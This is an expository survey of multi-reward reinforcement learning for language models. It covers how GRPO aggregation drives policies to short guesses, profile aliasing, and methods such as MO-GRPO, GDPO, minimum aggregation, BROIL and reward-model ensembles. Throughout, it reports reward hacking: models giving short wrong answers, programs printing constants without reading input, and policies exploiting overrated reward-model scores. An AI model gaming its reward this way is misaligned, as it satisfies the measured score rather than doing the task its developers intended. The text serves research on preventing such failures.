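Training on a sum can miss the answer with the highest total, as it did in the remainder problem. Li and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model in which the policy chooses between strategies rather than finished answers. A strategy such as working through the problem succeeds only some of the time, depending on how capable the language model is at that point in training. So an answer that satisfies both rewards can exist even though no strategy produces it reliably.

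### A choice between guessing and solving

The setup has two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward could be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The policy can write a short guess, try to solve the problem, or do something useless. The table gives the chance of each result.

| Strategy | Earns both | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
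| Solve | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Li and colleagues define the compatibility of the two rewards, $\eta$, as the chance that a response satisfies both. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. In this setup, the auxiliary reward is easier because guessing always earns it.

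Write $f(R_P, R_A)$ for the aggregation rule, with the primary score first. The rule is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the result the same, as it does for a sum with equal weights. Under any symmetric rule, the average reward for guessing exceeds the average reward for solving by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

With probability $\eta$, both strategies earn $f(1,1)$, so those cases don't contribute to the gap between them. In the remaining cases, a guess always earns exactly one reward, while an attempt to solve earns one with probability $\rho$ and otherwise nothing. Because $f$ is symmetric, either reward alone is worth the same, so the whole gap comes from failed attempts.

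When $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, solving gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing 10%, but guessing has the higher average plain sum, 1.10 compared with 1.01 for solving. If the designers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, solving is worth 0.83 to them and guessing 0.19.

Li and colleagues proved that GRPO under such a rule converges to guessing from any starting policy if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, earning one reward is better than earning none, and earning both is at least as good as earning one. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores sampling noise. It also covers exact policy gradient and GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

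The drift can be hard to see because true reward can rise before it falls. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of solving, 5% of guessing and 50% of doing something useless. Solving and guessing both earn more than the average reward of about 0.51, but the policy tries solving nine times as often. Under exact policy gradient, the first update therefore pushes solving up more than seven times as hard as guessing, and true reward rises. Once the useless strategy has almost disappeared, the average is above the 1.01 earned by solving but below the 1.10 earned by guessing, so the policy moves to guessing and true reward falls to 0.19.

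Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the designers value the primary reward at $w_P$ and the auxiliary at $w_A$, they lose $(1-\eta)(\rho w_P - w_A)$ when the policy guesses. If they valued brevity as much as correctness, they would lose nothing, because guessing would be the better strategy.

The theorem also describes a limit that a real run may never reach. The drift is slow when $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ is small, and in one example guessing took about a million updates to reach 99%. The setup keeps $\rho$ fixed, but real training can make a model better at solving, which narrows the gap.

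### Why a small weight is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward less weight. Solving has the higher average total reward whenever the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below $\rho$, so a primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1 should be safe on any problem where solving succeeds more than one time in nine. This boundary is exact for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

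The division breaks this rule on hard problems. Suppose that in a group of eight answers none is correct and one is short. Seven answers earn 0 and the short one earns its weight $w$. The mean is $w/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,w/8$, so the short answer's advantage is

$$\frac{w - w/8}{\sqrt{7}\,w/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The weight cancels. A brevity reward worth a thousandth of a point pushes the policy toward this answer as hard as one worth a full point. (The earlier GRPO example gave 2.47 for the same pattern, because it used the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.)

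If one of the other seven answers had been correct, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have worked as intended. The correct answer would have had an advantage of 2.63 and the short one −0.08. A small weight therefore works only when the model already finds some correct answers. Before training, the smallest Qwen model in Li and colleagues' experiments answered held-out mathematics problems correctly 6.8% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, 57% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and uneven difficulty makes that share larger.

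They also calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training ends in guessing. The table is for the case where no response can satisfy both rewards ($\eta = 0$).

| Success rate $\rho$ | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts mostly solving | GRPO, policy starts mostly guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
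| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 means that any weight below the primary weight is safe, and a 0 means that training led to guessing at every weight down to a thousandth. With GRPO, larger weights are safe than with the simple rule when problems are easy, but only smaller ones are safe when problems are hard. At success rates of 0.2 or less, no weight down to a thousandth was safe, even for a policy that began by mostly solving rather than guessing. Since a developer normally uses one weight for all prompts, the hardest prompts determine whether it is safe.

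### Experiments on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues then trained real models, with correctness as the primary reward and four auxiliary rewards. For mathematics, one auxiliary reward went to answers under 200 tokens and another to any negative final answer, although the right answer is negative on only about 5% of problems. For programming, one went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds and another to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The 200-token and 60-millisecond rewards represent goals a developer might have, brevity and speed. The negative-answer and 3-millisecond rewards deliberately introduce inherited flaws by imitating a bug in a grader.

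For each model, all runs started from the same version, used the same data and lasted 500 steps. Almost none had a KL penalty. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems where at least one of four sampled answers is correct, on 1,498 held-out mathematics problems.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
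| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal sum, no division by standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |

With the brevity reward, the larger model's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone, and all of them earned the brevity reward. The model scored 0.220, still above the untrained model's 0.076, but this comparison probably overstates the improvement. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off.

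The small weight worked in one of the four cases. With the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-4B scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, and gave negative answers about as rarely as it did with correctness alone. The same weights failed on the same model with the brevity reward, and on the smaller model with the negative-answer reward. Leaving the auxiliary reward out of a random half of the groups gave the same pattern of one success and three failures. One possible reason for the success is that only 0.5% of the untrained model's answers were negative, so it could learn to solve problems before it encountered many groups where only negative answers received any reward. Li and colleagues did not test this. On the smaller model, every auxiliary weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers, though lower weights took longer to do so.

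A KL penalty didn't help either. At a strength of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at 1 they learned almost nothing. Taking the minimum of the two scores or using a Lagrangian constraint also failed in most of the mathematics runs, while giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers preserved most of the accuracy.

The programming results were similar but less one-sided. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.593 with correctness alone to 0.350 with the speed reward added, and to 0.108 with the reward for stopping within 3 milliseconds. Some programs printed a constant without reading their input. But adding the speed reward increased the share of Qwen3-4B's programs that were both correct and faster than the human reference solution, from 16.4% to 20.1%. A developer who could test many programs and keep only the fast, correct ones might prefer the model trained on the sum. For the smaller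 model, the share of fast, correct programs fell as well, from 10.3% to 4.3%.

Training on the sum sometimes produced a real compromise in other models. With a brevity reward, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within the 128-token limit and kept an accuracy of at least 55%, compared with 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed to nine-token answers early in training, recovered, and finished at 57.9%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, the same model matched the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%, so stopping the run early would have hidden the failure.

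### Different profiles with the same total

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that one reward took over training even though the rewards hardly conflicted. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. The length reward gave full marks to answers of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, so for most problems a correct, well-formatted answer could fit well within the limit and earn full marks on all three rewards.

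Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. The finished model averaged 37.5% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 55.9% before training.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this drift to what they call profile aliasing, in which answers with very different lists of scores, or profiles, can have the same total. With equal weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length scores $[1,0,0]$, and a wrong answer that only has the right format scores $[0,1,0]$. Both total 1, so GRPO reinforces them equally.

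A tie gives both answers the same total reward, but the easier profile turns up more often among the sampled answers, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still. Eventually few groups contain a correct answer, and the accuracy reward has almost nothing left to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this second stage shortcut lock-in.

Changing the weights breaks some ties and creates others. Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. With these weights, a correct answer that fails the format and length checks scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes both. Accuracy improved to 45.9%, still well below that of the untrained model.

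### Weights that change during training

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each reward $i$ it tracks the recent average $\mu_i$, the spread $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average $\Delta_i$, and multiplies three factors:

$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\right)\text{softplus}\big(-k_p\Delta_i\big)$$

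Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_i$, $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ are settings. The function $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ is smooth and always positive. The factors are large for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. AMRP then scales the results so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length both average 0.95, all three rewards are pass-or-fail, and none has changed recently. Their settings for mathematics ($k_s = 5$, $\lambda = 1$) then give accuracy a weight of about 2.78 and format and length about 0.11 each. A well-formatted wrong answer of acceptable length totals 0.22, compared with 2 under equal weights.

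| Qwen3-4B, average of three benchmarks | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight for rewards that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP has the best accuracy. It scores about 10 points higher on accuracy than an older method that raises the weight of whichever reward is improving, but about 25 points lower on each of the other two scores. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to hard problems, where longer reasoning reaches the length limit before the model can finish its answer in the required format. That is probably a good trade for a mathematics model, but the unweighted average of the three scores is lower under AMRP (66.8) than under fixed weights (75.4).

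Training Qwen3-4B with fixed reward weights to answer questions with citations raised its citation score from 48.4 to 63.7 but barely changed its correctness score, which went from 37.1 to 38.4. In one case, the answer was the name Rob Davies, but the model described the Department of Trade and Industry and cited the document that contained the name. AMRP improved both scores more, reaching 74.6 for citations and 43.7 for correctness. These are mostly single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

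AMRP doesn't avoid the problem with small weights. In a group without a correct answer, the accuracy weight multiplies only zeros, so raising it can't help. AMRP may have worked because Yuan and colleagues started from a model that solved over half the benchmark problems, so many groups would have contained a correct answer. The two Qwen models in Li and colleagues' main mathematics runs started at about 5% and 7% accuracy.

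### When one reward varies more than the other

A reward can also dominate a sum because its scores are more spread out. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so a reward that gives every answer nearly the same score has little effect. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

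MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

If two rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original spread. Multiplying a reward by ten changes nothing, so the units of a learned reward no longer matter. But every reward also has equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge is a poor choice when one matters more than another, as safety matters more than style.

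In a translation test of MO-GRPO, the reward combined BLEURT, a learned score for translation quality, with a readability score. Training a small Llama model to translate into Chinese with ordinary GRPO raised the share of its outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while training with MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. A language model judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 33.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the MO-GRPO model's.

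Some of this failure occurred because the readability score rewarded text in the wrong language. Fixing the score helped nearly as much as changing how the rewards were combined. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same method to address the aliasing problem. With two answers in a group and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an answer that passes both checks gets no more credit than one that passes only one. GDPO standardises each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the better answer's advantage is 0.71 in the first case and 1.41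 in the second.

This doesn't separate every pair of profiles. Suppose the first reward gives three answers 1, 1, 0 and the second gives them 0, 0, 1. The two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues also describe this case, but they write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages where GRPO gives none.

In their experiments, GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code. On the AIME competition problems, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher and more answers stayed within the length limit. Yuan and colleagues also tried GDPO with fixed equal weights. Average accuracy was 52.5% instead of 37.5%, but still below that of the untrained model.

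### Equal influence and unequal difficulty

In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed like the plain sum. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward. On code, MO-GRPO did slightly better than the sum in most cases but never came close to training on correctness alone.

The two results are compatible because they concern different imbalances. In the translation runs, one reward varied more than the other. In Li and colleagues' runs, both rewards were on the same scale of 0 to 1, but one was easier for the model to earn.

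Standardising each reward separately can even favour the easier one. Take a group with six correct long answers, one short wrong answer and one answer that is neither correct nor short. Under an equal sum, the short wrong answer and the correct ones all total 1 and have an advantage of 0.38. Under MO-GRPO, the short answer gets 2.65 for being the only short one and −1.73 for being wrong, for a total of 0.91, while each correct answer gets only 0.20. GDPO's final rescaling keeps this order.

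The theorem about symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, so Li and colleagues calculated its behaviour numerically. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.9, a policy that mostly solves is unstable if the compatibility $\eta$ is below 0.18. Above that, the starting policy determines which strategy wins. So MO-GRPO is safer when one response can often satisfy both rewards. An easily read translation can also be accurate, which may be why MO-GRPO worked for translation.

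Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier, the model often pursues it whatever the weights. Verma (2026) reports a related problem in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. When a search agent was trained on a weighted sum of five rewards, its training reward rose but its held-out accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Four versions of GDPO did no better than a single reward that tied credit for good search behaviour to a correct answer. Verma blames correlations between the five rewards, but one GDPO version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the result is weak evidence about GDPO.

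### How far this applies to learned rewards

Most of these experiments combined only rule-based rewards. All of Li and colleagues' auxiliary rewards were synthetic, and the tasks in *GDPO* used checks for correctness, format, length and bugs. Such rewards often take only two values, which makes exact ties common. A reward model trained on human preferences gives nearly every answer a different score, so exact ties should be rare.

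The few tests with learned rewards gave milder results. Yuan and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from one reward model, ArmoRM. The three scores rose together, and AMRP raised their average only from 78.9 to 79.5. ArmoRM also did the final scoring, so the test couldn't show whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Ichihara and colleagues paired a learned preference model with a rule that rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO favored the learned reward, raising the Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 while lowering its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, although a developer might question whether such training is useful.

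The argument about small weights does apply to a learned reward, such as a preference model, combined with a verifier. If every answer in a group fails the verifier, all the differences in the total come from the learned reward, and GRPO scales them up to full size however small that reward's weight is. On the hardest problems, the policy would then train on the learned reward alone. None of these experiments combined a preference model with a verifier, so they don't show how much damage this does in practice.

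## Taking the lower of the two scores

Under a sum, a high enough score from one source can make up for any score from the other. Worst-case aggregation prevents this by giving each answer the lower of its two scores:

$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \min\big(R_1(x,y),\, R_2(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose a coding assistant writes two programs for the same request. A preference model supplies the learned reward, and the specified reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. Program P scores fairly well on both, while program Q gets a very high learned reward but fails nine in ten tests.

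| Answer | Learned | Specified | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

Adding the scores ranks Q above P, and taking the lower one reverses that order. A developer could also rank P first under the sum by multiplying the learned score by 0.25, but Q would move ahead again if its learned score rose from 3.0 to 3.3. Taking the lower score keeps Q at 0.1 however high its learned score rises.

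The rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose that for every answer at least one source doesn't overrate it, meaning that its score is no higher than the true reward. Then the lower score is no higher than the true reward either. It needn't be the same source each time. Averaging over a policy's answers gives

$$J_{\min}(\pi) \le J^*(\pi)$$

where $J^*$ is the average true reward, so the designers get at least as much true reward as the training score shows.

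*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) states that this condition rules out over-optimisation, the form of reward hacking it studies. That claim is slightly too strong. Under this condition the true reward is never below the minimum, but it can start well above the minimum and fall towards it during training. If one answer has a true reward of 5 and a lower score of 1, and another has a true reward of 2 and a lower score of 2, training on the minimum favours the second answer and loses 3 points of true reward.

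In the three-outcome example, A and B each have a minimum of 0 and C has 0.6, so the minimum picks C, as the sum does. The minimum would still pick C if each source gave it only 0.45, but no weighted sum would. This is useful if C is a sensible compromise. But if C has lost the warning about a drug interaction, the minimum creates a harmful new optimum that the sum would have avoided. The minimum protects against an inflated score from one source, but here both sources overrate C because neither scores the warning, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

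An answer that is best under both sources is also best under the minimum, but other answers can tie with it. For example, an answer that scores 1 and 0.5 gets the same minimum as one that scores 0.5 and 0.5, because only the lower score counts.

### Scores need a common zero

A learned reward's zero point is arbitrary. Shifting it doesn't change which answer wins under a sum, but it can under the minimum. If the preference model's scores were all 5 points higher, P would have 5.8 and Q 8.0, so the test results would always be lower and the learned reward would have no effect. If they were all 5 points lower, P would have −4.2 and Q −2.0, so Q would win and the tests would have no effect.

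Developers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale first. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) do this for several judges by correcting each one's offset and spread on separate calibration data. They point out that using the same correction for all prompts can still leave a judge too harsh or too lenient on a particular prompt. This does no harm when the scores are averaged, but when the lowest score is used, a judge that is much too harsh on a prompt alone determines every comparison between responses to that prompt.

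*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes the correction separately for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference model is. The method trains several such models, subtracts each model's average score for answers to the same prompt from its score for each answer, and then takes the minimum across the models.

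Taking the lower score works when all the scores estimate the same thing. A style score and a test result measure different things, so which one is lower depends on whether typical style is as good as a typical test result, and taking the minimum doesn't settle that.

### Wrong low scores and softer minimums

One wrongly low score is enough to give a good answer a low reward. If a buggy unit test fails a correct program, a high preference score can't make up for it. The problem gets worse as developers add sources. If each of five sources wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good answers get a low reward. A bad answer gets a high reward only if every source overrates it, but this can easily happen when the sources share a flaw.

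Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, sought a less extreme rule for an agent that learns from demonstrations. Several rewards could explain what the demonstrator did, so the agent keeps a probability distribution over them. Planning for the worst of these rewards can make the agent far too cautious. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway and, from *Inverse Reward Design*, an agent that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava.

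Their method, BROIL, uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average result over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases, so with $\alpha = 0.95$ it covers the worst 5%. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does under candidate reward $R$. With $\lambda = 1$ only the average counts, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the worst cases do.

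Suppose ten candidate rewards are equally likely. A cautious policy scores 5 under all of them, while a bold one scores 10 under nine and −20 under the tenth. The bold policy has the higher average, 7, but its minimum is −20. With $\alpha = 0.8$, CVaR averages its two worst results, −20 and 10, which gives −5. BROIL then picks the bold policy only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.83. If the −20 was a mistake, it still counts against the bold policy, but less than under the minimum.

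BROIL also scores a policy as a whole, whereas $R_{\min}$ scores each answer separately. A policy that flips a coin between outcomes A and B averages 0.5 under each source, so its worst average is 0.5. But $R_{\min}$ is 0 for every answer the policy gives, because each one is either long or curt.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a simulated factory that can replace a machine's parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a small risk of very high costs, which grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 candidate rewards and set $\alpha$ to 0.99. The policy never replaced anything with $\lambda = 1$, while with $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes earlier. Intermediate settings gave up a little average performance for much better results in the worst cases.

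In a second test, the agent saw a demonstration of one route to an exit that avoided red squares, but the route didn't pass through the squares where a shortcut through red was available. When the agent considered only the worst 5% of candidate rewards, it took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. Brown and colleagues then measured each policy relative to the demonstrator's score under the same candidate reward, and the agent avoided red completely. Subtracting the demonstrator's score gives each candidate reward a new zero point, so here too the choice of zero changed the behaviour. Both versions did better than an earlier worst-case method, whose agent avoided red but wandered on its way to the exit.

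The original BROIL requires a model of how actions change the world (the dynamics). *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to tasks with continuous movement and unknown dynamics.

With only two equally likely sources, there is little room for a compromise between the average and the minimum. Averaging over the worst three quarters of cases gives the lower score a weight of two thirds and the higher score one third. P then gets 0.73 and Q gets 1.07, so Q, the inflated answer, again scores higher.

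Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe a softened minimum that limits how much an inflated score can contribute. For $K$ sources it is

$$\tilde{R} = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This becomes the minimum as $\beta$ falls towards zero and the mean as $\beta$ grows. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the strength of the KL penalty as $\beta$. With two sources, the result is never more than $0.69\beta$ above the lower score. At $\beta = 0.5$, P gets 0.75 and Q gets 0.45, and Q would stay at about 0.45 even if its learned score were a million. Hahami and colleagues consider the plain minimum appropriate when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. Otherwise it wastes information by discarding every score except the lowest.

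### Coste and colleagues' test with reward model ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in RLHF for language models. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. The reward models used in training were smaller, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

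A small language model from the Pythia family wrote pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. They then trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

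The researchers compared a single reward model with three ways of combining the five: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the score when the models disagree. They optimised each reward in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ answers from the unchanged language model, with $n$ up to 12,500 here, and returns the highest-scoring one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, changes the language model, here over 3,000 steps.

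With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles scored about 30% higher than the average single model on the gold score when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean too far eventually lowered the gold score, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no such decline. But the answers chosen by the three rules beat those chosen by a single reward model at similar rates (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty), so most of the benefit came from having five models rather than from taking the lowest score.

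The choice of rule mattered more with PPO, which can move the model much further. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, the win rates were 50.8% for the mean, 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. Under the mean, disagreement among the 44-million-parameter reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training with noisy labels, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. One would expect this if the policy was exploiting whichever reward model overrated its answers.

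Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising the variance between its scores reduced over-optimisation under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance, and the result held when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold score. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

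The ensembles didn't fix factual errors in the sample answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained with PPO on a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma and then repeated several times that it was a major hub. Using the minimum score or the variance penalty made the answers less repetitive, but they put the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. Presumably none of the small reward models could check a distance, so even the lowest score for these answers was too high.

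### Later tests

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used larger models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, with a gold model built on Llama 3 8B and ensembles of four reward models. They compared their own method with existing ones, including the minimum and the variance penalty, and found that most of the existing methods still over-optimised. They attribute the ensembles' weakness to unfamiliar answers, which all four models can overrate together. These answers became more common as training went on. One of their reward models agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers resembled its training data, but on only 58.1% when they didn't.

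*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises for the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, so it doesn't rely on a few trained models having different flaws. The developer has to choose the correlation, and the paper searched nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 for each environment, including traffic control and blood glucose management. Taking the minimum over an ensemble doesn't require choosing a correlation, but the developer still determines how cautious it is by choosing how many models to train and how different to make them.

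### Requiring both rewards at once

The models in an ensemble all estimate the quality of an answer, but a correctness check and a brevity rule measure different things, so a low brevity score isn't evidence that a long answer is wrong. If both rewards are pass-or-fail, the minimum is 1 when an answer passes both and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues included this rule in their mathematics experiments. Their theorem about the drift to guessing doesn't cover the minimum, because a short wrong answer earns nothing under it. In their model, guessing and solving tie under the minimum, since each satisfies both rewards with the same probability $\eta$.

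The table gives pass@4 when the auxiliary reward was for negative final answers. The Qwen and Llama models had different problem sets, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a model family.

| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Equal sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
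| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.235 |

The smallest Qwen model stalled at 0.387 because it had few problems to learn from. About 95% of the problems have a right answer that isn't negative. No answer to these can pass both checks, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

The larger Qwen model collapsed to 0.051 and gave negative answers 76.1% of the time. This is likely because only negative answers earned a reward, so training could reinforce negative answers in general as well as correct reasoning. When the correct answer wasn't negative, a wrong negative answer scored 0, the same as the correct one. Taking the minimum therefore gives the same reward to a model that solves every problem and to one that solves only the 5% with negative answers and gives any negative number for the rest. It is unclear why this didn't happen to the smaller model.

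The guarantee held in all these runs because the minimum can't exceed the correctness reward. But on the Qwen problems the average minimum couldn't exceed about 0.05, so the guarantee was very weak there.

With the brevity reward, an answer could pass both checks, but both Qwen models still ended up writing nine-token guesses. Their pass@4 was 0.142 and 0.219, almost the same as with the sum. Guessing was a fairly good way to score well on the minimum. The smaller model's guesses were both correct and short 12.5% of the time, and the larger model's 20.5%. Models trained on correctness alone gave correct, short answers only 4.3% and 11.8% of the time, because most of their solutions were too long.

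The larger model could have done better than guessing, since under another rule in the same experiments, 33.2% of its answers were both correct and short. But before training, only 0.3% of its answers passed both checks, so there were few short worked solutions to reinforce.

The Llama models did better with the brevity reward. Under the minimum, both kept their accuracy between 55% and 62% while reasoning within the token limit. The larger model had also done this under the sum, but the 3-billion-parameter model had given bare answers, with an accuracy below 30%. Both models could already solve about half of their problems before training, so they probably produced more answers that passed both checks. A developer considering the minimum for two pass-or-fail rewards can sample answers from the model before training and count how many pass both.

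## Discounting a reward where it is uncertain

Taking the minimum of two scores uses the lower score even when it is less reliable. If each score came with an error bar, a developer could use both scores and allow for their reliability. *Precision weighting* gives more weight to the score with the smaller error bar. A *variance penalty* averages the scores and subtracts points when they disagree. These two methods can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

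### Weighting each source by its precision

Suppose two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ both measure the true reward, with independent Gaussian errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. With no prior opinion about the true reward, Bayes' rule gives the estimate and its error as

$$\hat r = \frac{r_1/\sigma_1^2 + r_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}}$$

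Each source is weighted by its precision, $1/\sigma^2$, so a source with an error of ±0.5 gets four times the weight of one with an error of ±1.

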